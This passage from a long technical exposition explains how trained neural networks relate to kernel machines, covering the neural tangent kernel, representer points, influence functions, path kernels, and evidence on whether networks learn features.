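P(c | x) = (sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the examples of c) / (sum of K(x, xᵢ) over all examples)

This is the kernel smoother. In the three-point example, class A has points at 0 and 1, class B has a point at 3, and the new input is at 2.2. The densities at the new input are proportional to 0.288 for A and 0.726 for B. Weighting them by the class frequencies, 2/3 and 1/3, gives class B a probability of 0.56, as before. The derivation also shows how to correct the vote if the training set contains the classes in the wrong proportions. If A and B are actually equally common, class B's probability rises to 0.726/(0.288 + 0.726),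 or 0.72.

Every bump must have the same volume for Z to cancel, and the kernel must not be negative, because densities are never negative. The Gaussian kernel meets both conditions. The NTK of a ReLU network can be negative, and without biases it also grows with the length of the input vectors, so its sums are not density estimates. That leaves only the least-squares argument for a wide network, and it doesn't show that individual examples have shares of the probability.

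### Adding probabilities and adding logits

In a vote, each training example adds its share of the total similarity to the probability of its own class. In a kernel machine followed by softmax, each example adds aᵢK(x, xᵢ) to a logit. With two classes and a logit difference of z, the odds of one class against the other are e^z. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

odds = exp(a₁K(x, x₁)) × exp(a₂K(x, x₂)) × …

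Suppose a new photograph is equally similar to seven cat images and three dog images in the training set, and has no similarity to the rest. In the kernel machine, let each cat image add 0.5 to the logit difference and each dog image subtract 0.5.

| Training images | Probability of "cat" in a vote | Probability of "cat" with added logits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cats, 3 dogs | 70% | 88% |
| One cat removed | 67% | 82% |
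| One dog added | 64% | 82% |
| Every image duplicated | 70% | 98% |
| All similarities halved | 70% | 73% |

The vote depends only on proportions, so it doesn't change if the data is duplicated or the kernel is rescaled. Logits formed by adding kernel terms do change, because they depend on totals. In the table, the coefficients stay fixed when the data is duplicated, but refitting would shrink them.

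In a vote, an example with a 1% share can move the probability by only about one percentage point. When examples add to the logits instead, each example's effect on the probability depends on all the others. A contribution of 0.5 raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises 99% only to 99.4%. Many weak similarities can also add up to near-certainty, because a class needs a logit lead of only 4.6 to reach 99%, however much similarity the other class has. In a vote, it would need 99% of the total similarity.

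### Why plain cross-entropy leaves the kernel regime

The squared loss reaches its minimum when the outputs equal the labels. Cross-entropy with one-hot labels has no minimum at finite logits, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only if a logit difference is infinite. With one training example, two classes and a fixed kernel value K, the logit difference z grows at the rate hK/(1 + e^z). If z starts at zero, then e^z + z = 1 + hKt at time t. The difference grows without limit but only logarithmically, reaching 6.9 when hKt is 1,000 and 13.8 when hKt is a million.

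Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that no finite ReLU network stays in the kernel regime forever under this loss. If the empirical NTK stayed close to its infinite-width limit at all times, the smallest eigenvalue of its Gram matrix would stay above some positive constant, and the outputs at all the training inputs would therefore go to infinity. Such outputs require large parameters, which also make the gradients large, so the NTK would grow without bound, contradicting the assumption that it stayed close to its limit.

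The theorem covers fully connected and residual networks with two classes. For some pair of inputs, the gap between the two kernels reaches at least λ_min/(2n²) at some point in training, regardless of width. Here n is the number of training examples and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix. With 1,000 examples, the bound is only λ_min divided by two million, so the theorem doesn't establish that the kernel changes much. If the training time is fixed in advance, a wide enough network still stays close to its kernel.

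The experiments show larger changes. Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 500 to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Over 100,000 passes through the data, the empirical NTK at three chosen inputs kept growing. Whether it grows without limit is still unknown.

### Two ways to stay in it

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* gives two conditions under which a wide network trained with cross-entropy follows its linearised version indefinitely. One is a ridge penalty of strength λ on the parameters' distance from their starting values. This penalty adds λ to the curvature of the training objective in every direction. The network's nonlinearity can reduce the curvature, but this effect shrinks as the network widens, so in a wide enough network the curvature stays above λ/2. The gradient then decays exponentially, and the parameters move a distance at most proportional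 to 1/λ.

Ordinary weight decay doesn't have this effect, because it pulls the parameters toward zero instead of toward their starting values. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* cites a result by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that weight decay eventually drives the output of an infinitely wide network to zero for every input. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the most common form of regularisation.

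The other condition is label smoothing, which replaces one-hot labels with targets that give every class some probability. With targets of 95% and 5%, the loss is smallest at a logit difference of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so the logits can converge to finite values. If the smoothing is slight, the theorem still requires a very wide network, because a constant in the proof shrinks exponentially as the smallest target probability approaches zero.

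Repeating the odd-even digit experiment gave results consistent with this. The NTK diverged with one-hot labels and settled some way from its starting value with label smoothing. It stayed almost constant with a penalty of λ = 0.01, even though the network was not especially wide.

In both cases the fixed kernel is the NTK of the logits. The NTK of the probabilities changes during training even in these networks, because softmax is nonlinear. The kernel regime therefore gives a kernel sum for each logit, not for each probability.

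### Kernel value times residual

With the ridge penalty, the kernel sum follows from a single condition. At the end of training, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel, so λ(θ − θ₀) equals the sum of each example's parameter gradient times its residual, the target minus the predicted probability. Taking the inner product with the gradient at x gives

zⱼ(x) = f₀ⱼ(x) + (1/λ) Σ K(x, xᵢ) (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)

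Here zⱼ(x) is the logit of class j and f₀ⱼ(x) is its value before training. The target yᵢⱼ is 1 if example i belongs to class j and 0 otherwise, and pᵢⱼ is the trained network's probability for that class at xᵢ. The formula is implicit because the probabilities on the right depend on the logits on the left, so solving it requires finding the logits at all the training inputs together.

If the network assigns 99.9% probability to a training example's labelled class, the example's residual for that class is 0.001. If it assigns only 10%, the residual is 0.9, and the example contributes 900 times as much at the same similarity. The largest residuals belong to examples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. A typical cat example whose neighbours are also cats contributes very little, although removing all those examples together would change the prediction completely.

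Softmax probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so an example's residual is always positive for its own class and negative for every other class. When the kernel value is positive, each example raises the logit of its own class and lowers the others. This makes the sum more like a vote than exact kernel regression is. In the three-point example, the class A point at 0 had a coefficient of +0.115 for class B because a least-squares fit can overshoot 0 or 1, which reverses the sign of a residual.

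For the same three points, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, λ = 0.1 and initial outputs of zero, the logit difference in favour of class B at 2.2 has these parts:

| Training point | Class | Similarity | Residual for B | Contribution to the logit difference | Factor on the odds of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.089 | −0.119 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1 | A | 0.487 | −0.136 | −0.66 | 0.52 |
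| 3 | B | 0.726 | 0.175 | 1.27 | 3.56 |

The contributions add up to 0.50 and the factors multiply to 1.65, so class B gets 62%. The smoother gave it 56%.

Label smoothing without a penalty gives a different sum. The network reaches its targets exactly, so all the residuals go to zero and the formula no longer applies. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* shows that the trained network instead performs kernel regression on the logits of the smoothed targets. With targets of 95% and 5%, each label becomes +2.94 or −2.94, and the inverse Gram matrix K⁻¹ returns with its negative weights. Class B's probability at 2.2 is then 74%. Two networks with the same kernel and training points can thus weight those points differently if their training keeps the logits finite in different ways.

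The initial function f₀ is also harder to remove than under the squared loss. The residuals depend nonlinearly on f₀, so averaging the logits of many networks doesn't in general give the logits of a network whose initial output was zero.

### Representer points

A similar formula holds for networks of any width if the sum uses only the last layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network whose training penalises the squared size of the last layer's weights. When training has converged, the gradient with respect to those weights is zero. Under cross-entropy, each logit is then a constant times the sum over training examples of

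residual × inner product of the last-layer features of x and xᵢ

The features are the outputs of the layer before the logits. Their inner product is the part of the NTK that comes from the last layer's weights, so this is the same kind of sum with a simpler kernel. Yeh and colleagues call training examples with positive terms excitatory and those with negative terms inhibitory.

In one case, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. The most inhibitory training images contained antelopes together with other animals, but were labelled as the other animal. Nearest neighbours from the class "deer" would not have revealed this problem.

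The theorem requires precise convergence, which ordinary training rarely reaches. Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer of an existing network with a penalty so that it reproduces the network's own probabilities. Refitting a 16-layer image classifier took less than a minute, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals on both training and test images.

They also tested whether the method finds wrong labels. In a logistic regression on images of cars and horses, they flipped 40% of the labels and then checked examples in order of their coefficients. Checking in this order found as many wrong labels as an established influence method, and correcting them gave higher test accuracy. The ordering used only the coefficients, which are proportional to the residuals, so the experiment shows that poorly fitted examples are often mislabelled but doesn't test the similarities.

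The formula's main weakness is that it treats the features as fixed, even though every training example helped shape them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists this as a disadvantage compared with influence functions, which account for the entire model.

### Why matching accuracy is too weak a test

An explanation by kernel sum should at least reproduce the network's outputs. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this for kernels that involve all the layers. They computed a trained network's empirical NTK and fitted a new kernel machine with softmax to the same training labels. The kernel machine is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. Their main kernel, the trace NTK, sums the gradient inner products over all the classes and rescales the result so that every input has similarity 1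 to itself.

Earlier studies had mostly checked whether surrogates matched the network's test accuracy. Two classifiers can both be 93% accurate and make different mistakes, so Engel and colleagues compared the probabilities that the network and its surrogate give to the correct class. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the fraction of pairs of test inputs that the two models rank in the same order minus the fraction they rank in opposite orders. For the trace NTK, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of network and data set. If there were no ties, the models agreed on the order of 85% to 94% of pairs.

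Their results for an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 illustrate how little accuracy reveals:

| Kernel of the surrogate | Accuracy minus the network's, in points | Rank correlation | Rate of shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | −0.30 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Last-layer features | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | −0.30 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The pseudo-NTK approximates the NTK with less compute by using the gradient of the sum of all the logits, here compressed by a random projection. All three surrogates match the network's accuracy almost perfectly, but their rank correlations differ widely. The rate of shared errors measures how often both models give the same wrong answer to the same image.

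Rank correlation has limits too. It depends only on the order of the surrogate's probabilities, so it stays the same if they are all too high or too low. Any two competent classifiers are also likely to show some agreement, because they tend to do well on the same images. And which kernel looks better can depend on the measure. For BERT, a language model, the trace NTK had the higher rank correlation (0.81 against 0.52 for the last-layer kernel), but the last-layer kernel had the higher rate of shared errors (0.91 against 0.67).

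Engel and colleagues then divided each surrogate logit among the training examples. They never saw a few examples dominate the sum, most of which came from a very large number of small contributions. Showing a user the five most influential images could therefore be misleading. However, the contributions were spread less evenly when the kernel was not rescaled, so the even spread may reflect the chosen kernel more than the network.

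Engel and colleagues tested the similarities more directly with a backdoor experiment. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and relabeled those images as one target class. They then flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the trace NTK, this rule caught every test image with the square and raised almost no false alarms. With last-layer features, it caught about half, and fewer than 2% of the images it flagged had the square.

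### The same predictions from different contributions

A surrogate can reproduce every output and still assign credit to training examples incorrectly. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, moving weight from one copy's coefficient to the other's doesn't change any prediction, but changes how much each copy seems to matter.

Shin, Rho and Kang (2026), in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, prove a more general version. A data Shapley value measures how much a training example adds to performance, averaged over all the orders in which the examples could be added to the training set. For kernel regression, Shin and colleagues show that a good approximation of the kernel gives good Shapley values, but that an approximation can give good predictions without giving good Shapley values. They construct cases where an approximation from a random subset of the training examples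 almost always preserves the prediction exactly, yet gets the values of some examples wrong by a constant fraction.

The same problem appeared in practice with the empirical NTK of BERT on 2,000 film reviews. An approximation from a random subset and one from the largest eigenvalues had similar prediction errors, but the Shapley values from the random subset were less accurate.

In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) replaced the training data of an 18-layer image network with five synthetic gradients, each a mixture of gradients from many images. The resulting kernel model agreed with the network on 78% of test images. This compression reduces computation, but the kernel sum no longer has a term for any individual training image.

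### Removing training examples

A stronger test is to remove training examples, retrain, and check whether the predicted change occurs. A kernel smoother doesn't need refitting, because the shares determine the change exactly. Removing the point at 1 raises class B's share at 2.2 from 0.56 to 0.89.

For the softmax kernel machine, an example's contribution differs from the effect of removing it and refitting. The point at 1 contributes −0.66 to the logit difference in favour of B, so deleting its term would raise the difference by 0.66. After refitting on the other two points, the difference rises by only 0.55 because their residuals change. The point at 0 has lost the neighbour that supported its label, so its residual grows from 0.12 to 0.16, which replaces part of the removed contribution. The residual of the point at 3 shrinks slightly.

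An influence function accounts for such adjustments. Each training example has a weight in the loss, with 1 for normal training and 0 for removal. The example's influence is the rate at which an output, such as the loss on a test image, changes with that weight. Convex problems have a simple formula for influence. For deep networks, researchers long relied on approximations, but *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact value by differentiating backward through every step of the training run.

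To evaluate the method, they retrained the network many times with the same initial parameters and data order, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training data. For each subset, they added up the influences of the removed examples to predict the new test loss. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, it was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance.

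One of the weaker methods, TRAK, compares randomly projected gradients of trained networks, much as the empirical NTK does. Its low score is evidence against treating similarities under the final kernel as the effects of individual examples. The test is somewhat unfair, though, because TRAK predicts the average over many random starts, while Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions for a single network.

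The high scores don't show that the network is a vote either. Any smooth function is nearly linear for small changes, so the effects of small removals add up whatever the network computes. The method's predictions got worse when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data. Influences describe small changes around the full training set, and they need not add up to the network's prediction. The method also requires training that responds smoothly to the weights, and many standard training procedures have to be modified to meet this requirement.

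Another limitation is that each test input needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a way to reduce this compute when there are many test inputs. One backward pass can return the influences on any weighted mixture of test losses, so Chen, Golubovic and colleagues measure a few well-chosen mixtures and reconstruct the individual influences from those. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, this beat the other computationally feasible methods at a range of compute budgets.

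Chen and colleagues also found that the best mixtures depend on the goal. It is best to concentrate on the test inputs with the largest influences when the goal is to recover the influences accurately, but to count every test input equally when the goal is to predict the results of removal.

### Building the vote into the classifier

An actual vote can also replace the softmax layer, so that the explanation and the classifier are the same thing. *GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that classifies graphs, such as molecules. After training, it discards the network's last layer and uses the remaining layers to compute features. For each new graph, it finds the 50 nearest training graphs and looks for the non-negative weights on them that best reproduce the new graph's position in the kernel's feature space. It then scales the weights to add up to 1 and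 uses them to average the neighbors' one-hot labels.

If negative weights were allowed, this procedure would give the kernel regression weights, K(x, X)K⁻¹, computed on the neighbours. In the three-point example, those are −0.25, 0.55 and 0.65. When negative weights are not allowed, the point at 0 gets no weight and the other two get 0.37 and 0.63. These weights still correct for redundant neighbours, as K⁻¹ does, but none is negative, so they can be read as shares of a vote in which class B gets 63%.

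On the NCI1 benchmark, the vote outperformed softmax when Bolević and colleagues used the version of the network that had done best on validation data. After 90 passes through the training data, the vote's accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.9% for softmax. With the network from the end of training, the vote generally did worse than softmax. These results come from a single data set, so they show only that a vote can be competitive if the features are good. The weights show exactly how the labels combine, but the training graphs also shaped the features, so removing one could change which neighbours are used in the vote.

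## Trained networks whose kernel changes

When a network leaves the kernel regime, its prediction is still a sum over the training examples, because every training step changes each output by kernel values times errors. But the kernel changes from step to step, partly in response to the labels, so nobody can compute the sum without training the network. The kernel after training often predicts much better than the initial one. It also tends to give inputs of the same class high similarity, even if they are far apart.

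### The path kernel

Domingos starts from the equation for the change in the output that the chain rule gave earlier. With a changing kernel and a general loss, it reads

df_t(x)/dt = h Σ K_t(x, xᵢ) rᵢ(t)

Here K_t is the empirical NTK at time t, and rᵢ(t) is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at training example i. Under the squared loss, rᵢ(t) is simply the current error, yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ). Domingos adds up the changes over the whole of training, from time 0 to time T:

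f_T(x) = f₀(x) + h Σ ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) rᵢ(t) dt

This holds for any width and any architecture, as long as the output is a smooth function of the parameters. To turn it into a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel, K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ(x) K_path(x, xᵢ)

The coefficient aᵢ(x) is h times the average of rᵢ(t) over training, with more weight on the times when xᵢ was more similar to x. This weighting makes the coefficient depend on x.

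### A kernel that adapts to the labels

A tiny network shows how labels get into the kernel. Let f(x) = a(w · x), where a is a single number and w is a weight vector with two entries. The gradient with respect to w is ax, and the gradient with respect to a is w · x, so the NTK is

K(x, x′) = a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′)

Train this network on the four points in the table, whose labels depend only on the first coordinate. Start from a = 0.5 and w = (0, 0), and use gradient flow on the squared loss. Training ends at a = 1.06 and w = (0.94, 0), where the output equals the first coordinate. The table compares each training point with the point (1, 1.2):

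| Training point | Label | Distance | NTK before training | NTK after training | Contribution to the output at (1, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | +1 | 0 | 0.61 | 3.65 | 0.492 |
| (1, −1.2) | +1 | 2.4 | −0.11 | 0.38 | 0.008 |
| (−1, 1.2) | −1 | 2.0 | 0.11 | −0.38 | 0.008 |
| (−1, −1.2) | −1 | 3.1 | −0.61 | −3.65 | 0.492 |

Before training, (1, 1.2) is more similar to (−1, 1.2), which has a different label, than to (1, −1.2), which has the same label. Training reverses this order. As w grows along the first coordinate, the second term of the kernel adds a multiple of the product of the two points' first coordinates, which is positive when the points have the same label. If the labels had depended on the second coordinate, w would have grown along that coordinate instead, and the same network would have ended with a different kernel.

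The last column gives each training point's integral in Domingos's formula, and the four contributions add up to the final output of 1. The point (1, −1.2) contributes almost nothing because its early and late effects nearly cancel. Early in training, its kernel value is negative and it lowers the output at (1, 1.2). Later, the value is positive and it raises the output.

This sign change is also a problem for the version with coefficients. The integral of the kernel between these two points starts negative and later becomes positive, so at some moment it is zero. The point's contribution is not zero at that moment, so its coefficient would have to be infinite. Courtois, Morel and Arias (*Can neural networks extrapolate?*, 2022) find the coefficients hard to interpret anyway and suggest stopping at the integral, which avoids this problem.

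### Finite steps, mini-batches and Adam

Real training takes finite steps, so the integral becomes a sum over steps. Courtois and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates. For a fixed total training time, this bound is proportional to the learning rate h.

*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) gives a correction that can remove most of this error. The correction is a second sum over the training examples, proportional to h, whose kernel gives more weight to parameter directions in which the loss curves more steeply. In a linear model with one training example, a kernel value of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps leave 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, of the original error. Gradient flow predicts 0.368, and the corrected version predicts 0.350.

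Most training also uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Practitioners often add momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward into later steps. The optimiser RMSprop instead scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam does both. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended Domingos's formula to all four methods by approximating the steps with a continuous random process:

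| Method | What changes in the sum | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | The formula gives an average over random batches | Proportional to h |
| SGD with momentum | Each training gradient also acts on later steps, with decreasing weight | Proportional to h |
| RMSprop | The kernel gives less weight to parameters with large recent gradients | Proportional to h |
| Adam | Both of the changes above | Proportional to √h |

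With a typical momentum setting of 0.9, a gradient loses about 10% of its weight at each step. The kernel then compares the current gradient at x with a training example's gradient from an earlier step.

These theorems describe the average over many training runs, and a single run can deviate from it. They also require smooth networks, so a ReLU network satisfies the conditions only between the moments when a unit switches on or off. Guo and colleagues leave the general case open. The Adam theorem also assumes that the momentum setting approaches 1 as the learning rate shrinks, but practitioners usually keep it at 0.9.

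Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, had already found a version that is exact for a single run with steps of any size. The parameters move in a straight line during each step, so the change in the output at x is the dot product of the parameter change and the average gradient at x along that line. The parameter change is a sum of training gradients taken at the start of the step. The exact kernel is therefore the dot product of the average gradient at x and the starting gradient at xᵢ. With mini-batches, each step's sum covers only the examples in the batch.

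Bell and colleagues checked this on a ReLU network trained to separate three clusters of points in 100 dimensions. They reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision using 100 points along each line to approximate the average. On handwritten digits, a single point per line, which amounts to the discrete form of Domingos's formula, gave a poor match, and they used 200 points to get an accurate one. The method needs the saved parameters from every training step and the gradients of every training example at each step, so it takes a lot of computation and storage for all but small networks.

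### Does the formula predict anything?

If the coefficients may depend on x, the equation can represent any function g. Take a single training example x₁ whose path kernel with x is nonzero for every x, and set a₁(x) = (g(x) − f₀(x)) / K_path(x, x₁). The formula then returns g exactly. The content of Domingos's theorem is therefore in how the kernel and the coefficients arise from the training path. Finding that path requires training the network, so the formula can account for a prediction afterwards but does not help forecast it.

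Domingos replies that his coefficients still play much the same role as example weights in other kernel machines, since examples get more weight if the loss was more sensitive to them during training. He adds that the new input enters the learned part only through kernel values. His reply is correct but doesn't limit what those kernel values can be.

Courtois and colleagues improve on this by showing that, at each moment, the rate at which the output changes is exactly a kernel machine whose coefficients rᵢ(t) are the same for every x. The trained network is then a sum of very many kernel machines, each with its own kernel, though the kernels still depend on the training path.

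Bell and colleagues combine these into one kernel machine with constant coefficients for networks trained with cross-entropy. They treat the logarithm of the softmax probability as the network's output. The loss is then minus the output for the true class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1 and every example gets the same coefficient throughout training. The residuals that would have made the coefficients unequal are now part of the kernel, because the gradient of a log-probability is the sum of the logit gradients, each multiplied by target minus probability. An example that the network already fits therefore has a gradient close to zero and almost no similarity to any input. The kernel also has to mark each input as a training or a test input, because it computes their gradients differently.

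Another repair compares gradients of the loss instead of the output. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses this "loss path kernel", which is symmetric and valid by construction. By the same chain rule, the loss on a new example falls by an equally weighted sum of its kernel values with the training examples. However, computing the loss on the new example requires its label, so this kernel can be used to bound a network's errors but not to classify an unlabelled photograph.

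Domingos's formula does not indicate in advance which networks will learn a task, as an experiment by Courtois and colleagues illustrates. They trained convolutional networks on strings of 128 bits containing exactly ten ones. At every position, the network had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. One architecture, built for this task, learned the exact rule whenever its width was 8 or more, and its error on strings with twenty ones was about 10⁻⁷. Narrower versions learned the rule only when training started very close to it, although a width of 2 is enough to represent it. Enlarging a single filter also stopped the network from converging. Apart from the kink in the ReLU, the formula covers all of these networks equally.

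### Fixed kernels against trained networks

The first large comparisons gave mixed results on whether the kernel's change improves predictions. In 2020 Lee, Schoenholz and others found that infinite-width kernels performed better than finite-width fully connected networks but worse than finite-width convolutional ones. A comment under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a forum post from around 2021, summarises another study, which compared ordinary training of finite networks with the solution given by their empirical NTK. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but did not close it.

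Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, measured how the kernel improves during training. He trained networks to tell 3s from 8s, 5s from 6s, and cats from dogs. At several points between 0 and 200 passes through the data, he took the empirical NTK and used it in a hard-margin support vector machine, a kernel machine that separates the training classes by the widest possible gap. With fully connected networks on the digits and convolutional networks on cats and dogs, the kernel became much more accurate within a few passes. With convolutional networks on the digits, the untrained kernel was already good and had little room to improve.

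For much of training, the kernel machine was more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, though the network later caught up. The similarities between examples therefore form early, and the remaining passes mostly use them to fit the labels. A kernel taken early in training thus has some predictive value, because it indicates an accuracy that the network will take much longer to reach.

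Long also found that shifting an image by one pixel, rotating it slightly or zooming in usually changed its gradient less after training than before. Adding shifted and rotated copies to the training data did not strengthen this effect, although such copies are known to improve accuracy. In the convolutional networks, swapping two opposite quarters of an image changed the gradient more after training than before, so the trained kernel depended more on the image's overall layout. Larger learning rates produced better kernels. Since the kernel regime requires small learning rates, this suggests that feature learning is part of why large ones work well.

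More recently, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, concluded that even very wide networks don't match their kernels well in practice. They drew random target functions from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. Kernel regression with that NTK is then the best possible predictor. Each of the 50 trials had 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates, two thirds of them for training, and the networks' hidden layers had 10,000 units. The root mean squared errors were:

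| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK with biases (one-layer version generated the data) | 0.0629 | 0.0629 |
| NTK without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Covariance of untrained networks | 0.0634 | 0.0635 |

Liu and colleagues stress that adding a second layer reduces the network's error by about 7% but hardly changes the kernel's error. But the one-layer kernel is already optimal for these data, so a second layer could not improve it.

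The threefold gap between networks and kernels is more likely to come from unfinished training than from the networks' random initial functions. Kernel regression describes the end of training, and with a learning rate of 0.002 the directions with small eigenvalues may still be far from converged after 3,000 passes. A single network also keeps a remainder of its random initial function, which kernel regression leaves out. But the covariance of that function is one part of the NTK, so if the networks used the same scaling as the kernel, the remainder should be no larger than the kernel's own error, and the two together would give an error of at most about 0.09. The experiment shows that a width of 10,000 does not guarantee agreement between networks and kernels, but it doesn't show that the kernel changed.

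### Predicting superconductors

The most direct comparison of the kernels before and after training dates from October 2026. Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, trained a network to predict the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting, using only the proportions of its chemical elements. This is regression and not classification, and the errors are in kelvin. Their data set contains 16,414 compounds. They then used the network's NTK in kernel regression with a ridge penalty:

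| Predictor | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Kernel regression, NTK after training | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Kernel regression, NTK before training | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel nearly matches the network, which suggests that most of what the network learned is in its final similarities. But the tenfold gap between the trained and untrained kernels probably overstates the benefit of training. The average transition temperature is about 17.5 K, so predicting 0 K for every compound would give a smaller mean error than the untrained kernel. A well-tuned regression shouldn't do worse than this constant prediction. Kaplan and colleagues also don't report a training and test split for these figures. If the network was trained on the compounds in the comparison, their labels had already shaped the kernel.

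The trained kernel groups some materials with very different compositions. For example, CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ are close neighbours despite having no element in common. Both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were unusually heavy, but the network never received this as a label. Kaplan and colleagues picked this pair out of thousands of compounds, so it may not be typical.

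Neighbours under this kernel can have very different transition temperatures. Around one copper-based superconductor, compounds at almost zero distance differ by about 20 K in either direction. A vote among those neighbours would predict poorly, although kernel regression with the same NTK has a mean error of only 2.24 K. This is partly because the distance ignores the overall size of the gradients, which the regression can use. The regression can also give similar compounds positive and negative coefficients, and so pick up small differences between them. A trained kernel can therefore reproduce a network's predictions without those predictions being a vote among near neighbours.

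### Neighbours on a ring

In classification, an input's nearest neighbours under a trained kernel tend to share its label. Guo and colleagues showed this with two classes in the plane, one on a circle of radius 1 and the other filling a disc of radius 0.89 inside it. For several inputs, they marked the 100 most similar training points. By ordinary distance, these points include both classes, because the gap between the circle and the disc is only 0.11. Under the empirical NTK, rescaled so that every input has similarity 1 to itself, the 100 neighbours changed during training until most of them belonged to the same class as the input.

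Courtois and colleagues had run almost the same experiment four years earlier with a disc of radius 0.5, and found that a point's neighbours under the trained kernel resembled its neighbours by ordinary distance. The width of the gap probably explains the difference. A network can't fit the labels across a narrow gap without changing which points count as neighbours, but with a gap of 0.5 it can, because most of a point's ordinary neighbours already share its class.

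Guo and colleagues trained one small tanh network on a one-dimensional sine curve and another on a square wave, which jumps between −1 and +1. For the sine curve, nearby inputs had similar gradients. For the square wave, two inputs on either side of a jump could be very close on the line but far apart in gradient space. Conversely, Domingos points out that the peaks of a sine wave can all be similar in gradient space, however far apart they are on the line.

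Guo and colleagues compared 100 handwritten digits with each other, and did the same with 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. Before training, the similarities within and between classes were mixed. After training, they were high within each class and close to zero between classes.

Guo and colleagues also report that a linear boundary in gradient space separates the circle from the disc. This adds little, because Courtois and colleagues had shown that such a boundary exists for any network that has a linear last layer and classifies all its training points correctly, whatever the network has learned. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the list of outputs from the layer before, so a weighted sum of the gradient's entries can reproduce the network's output exactly.

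### Can a fixed kernel learn features?

Domingos concluded from his formula that deep learning does not discover new representations of the data. In his view, it relies on predefined features, which are the gradients of a predefined function, and gradient descent only selects among them. In the four-point example, the features of an input x are ax and w · x. The architecture fixes these expressions in advance, but the value of w comes from the labels, and the similarities between inputs change with w. Domingos is right if a feature is any function that the architecture makes available, but the network did learn a feature if learning a feature means changing which inputs count as similar.

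The forum post makes the opposite complaint, that models with a fixed kernel don't learn features, meaning task-relevant patterns that hidden units come to detect, such as curves or cats. In the kernel regime, each hidden unit's output changes by only about 1/√N during training, where N is the width. A unit that detects cars would therefore have to exist before training, which is extremely unlikely. The post adds that fixed-kernel models can't properly explain transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and adapt it to another with much less data.

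John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed this in the comments. He first doubted an argument based on a single training step, but accepted the point when the post's author referred him to the proof by Jacot and colleagues. He then argued that a feature need not be a single unit. Many tiny changes can add up to a large one if they all point the same way, which is how the output itself changes. The author agreed that some combinations of units change noticeably, but maintained that almost all do not.

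Wentworth argued that learning one task still gives a network a better starting point for a second. The author replied that this helps only if the shared pattern relates to the output in the same way in both tasks. If the second task used the same images with all labels reversed, learning the first would make the second harder to learn, even though the useful patterns in the images would be the same. The one transfer study that Wentworth had found turned out to use the kernel of an already trained network. Wentworth said that the accuracy gaps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet moved him moderately towards the author's view.

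The author's argument holds for the kernel regime. Training on the first task doesn't change the kernel, so the network learns the second task using the same similarities as a fresh network would. The results of Long and of Kaplan and colleagues support the further claim that practical networks gain accuracy by changing their kernels, at least on tasks where the initial kernel is poor.

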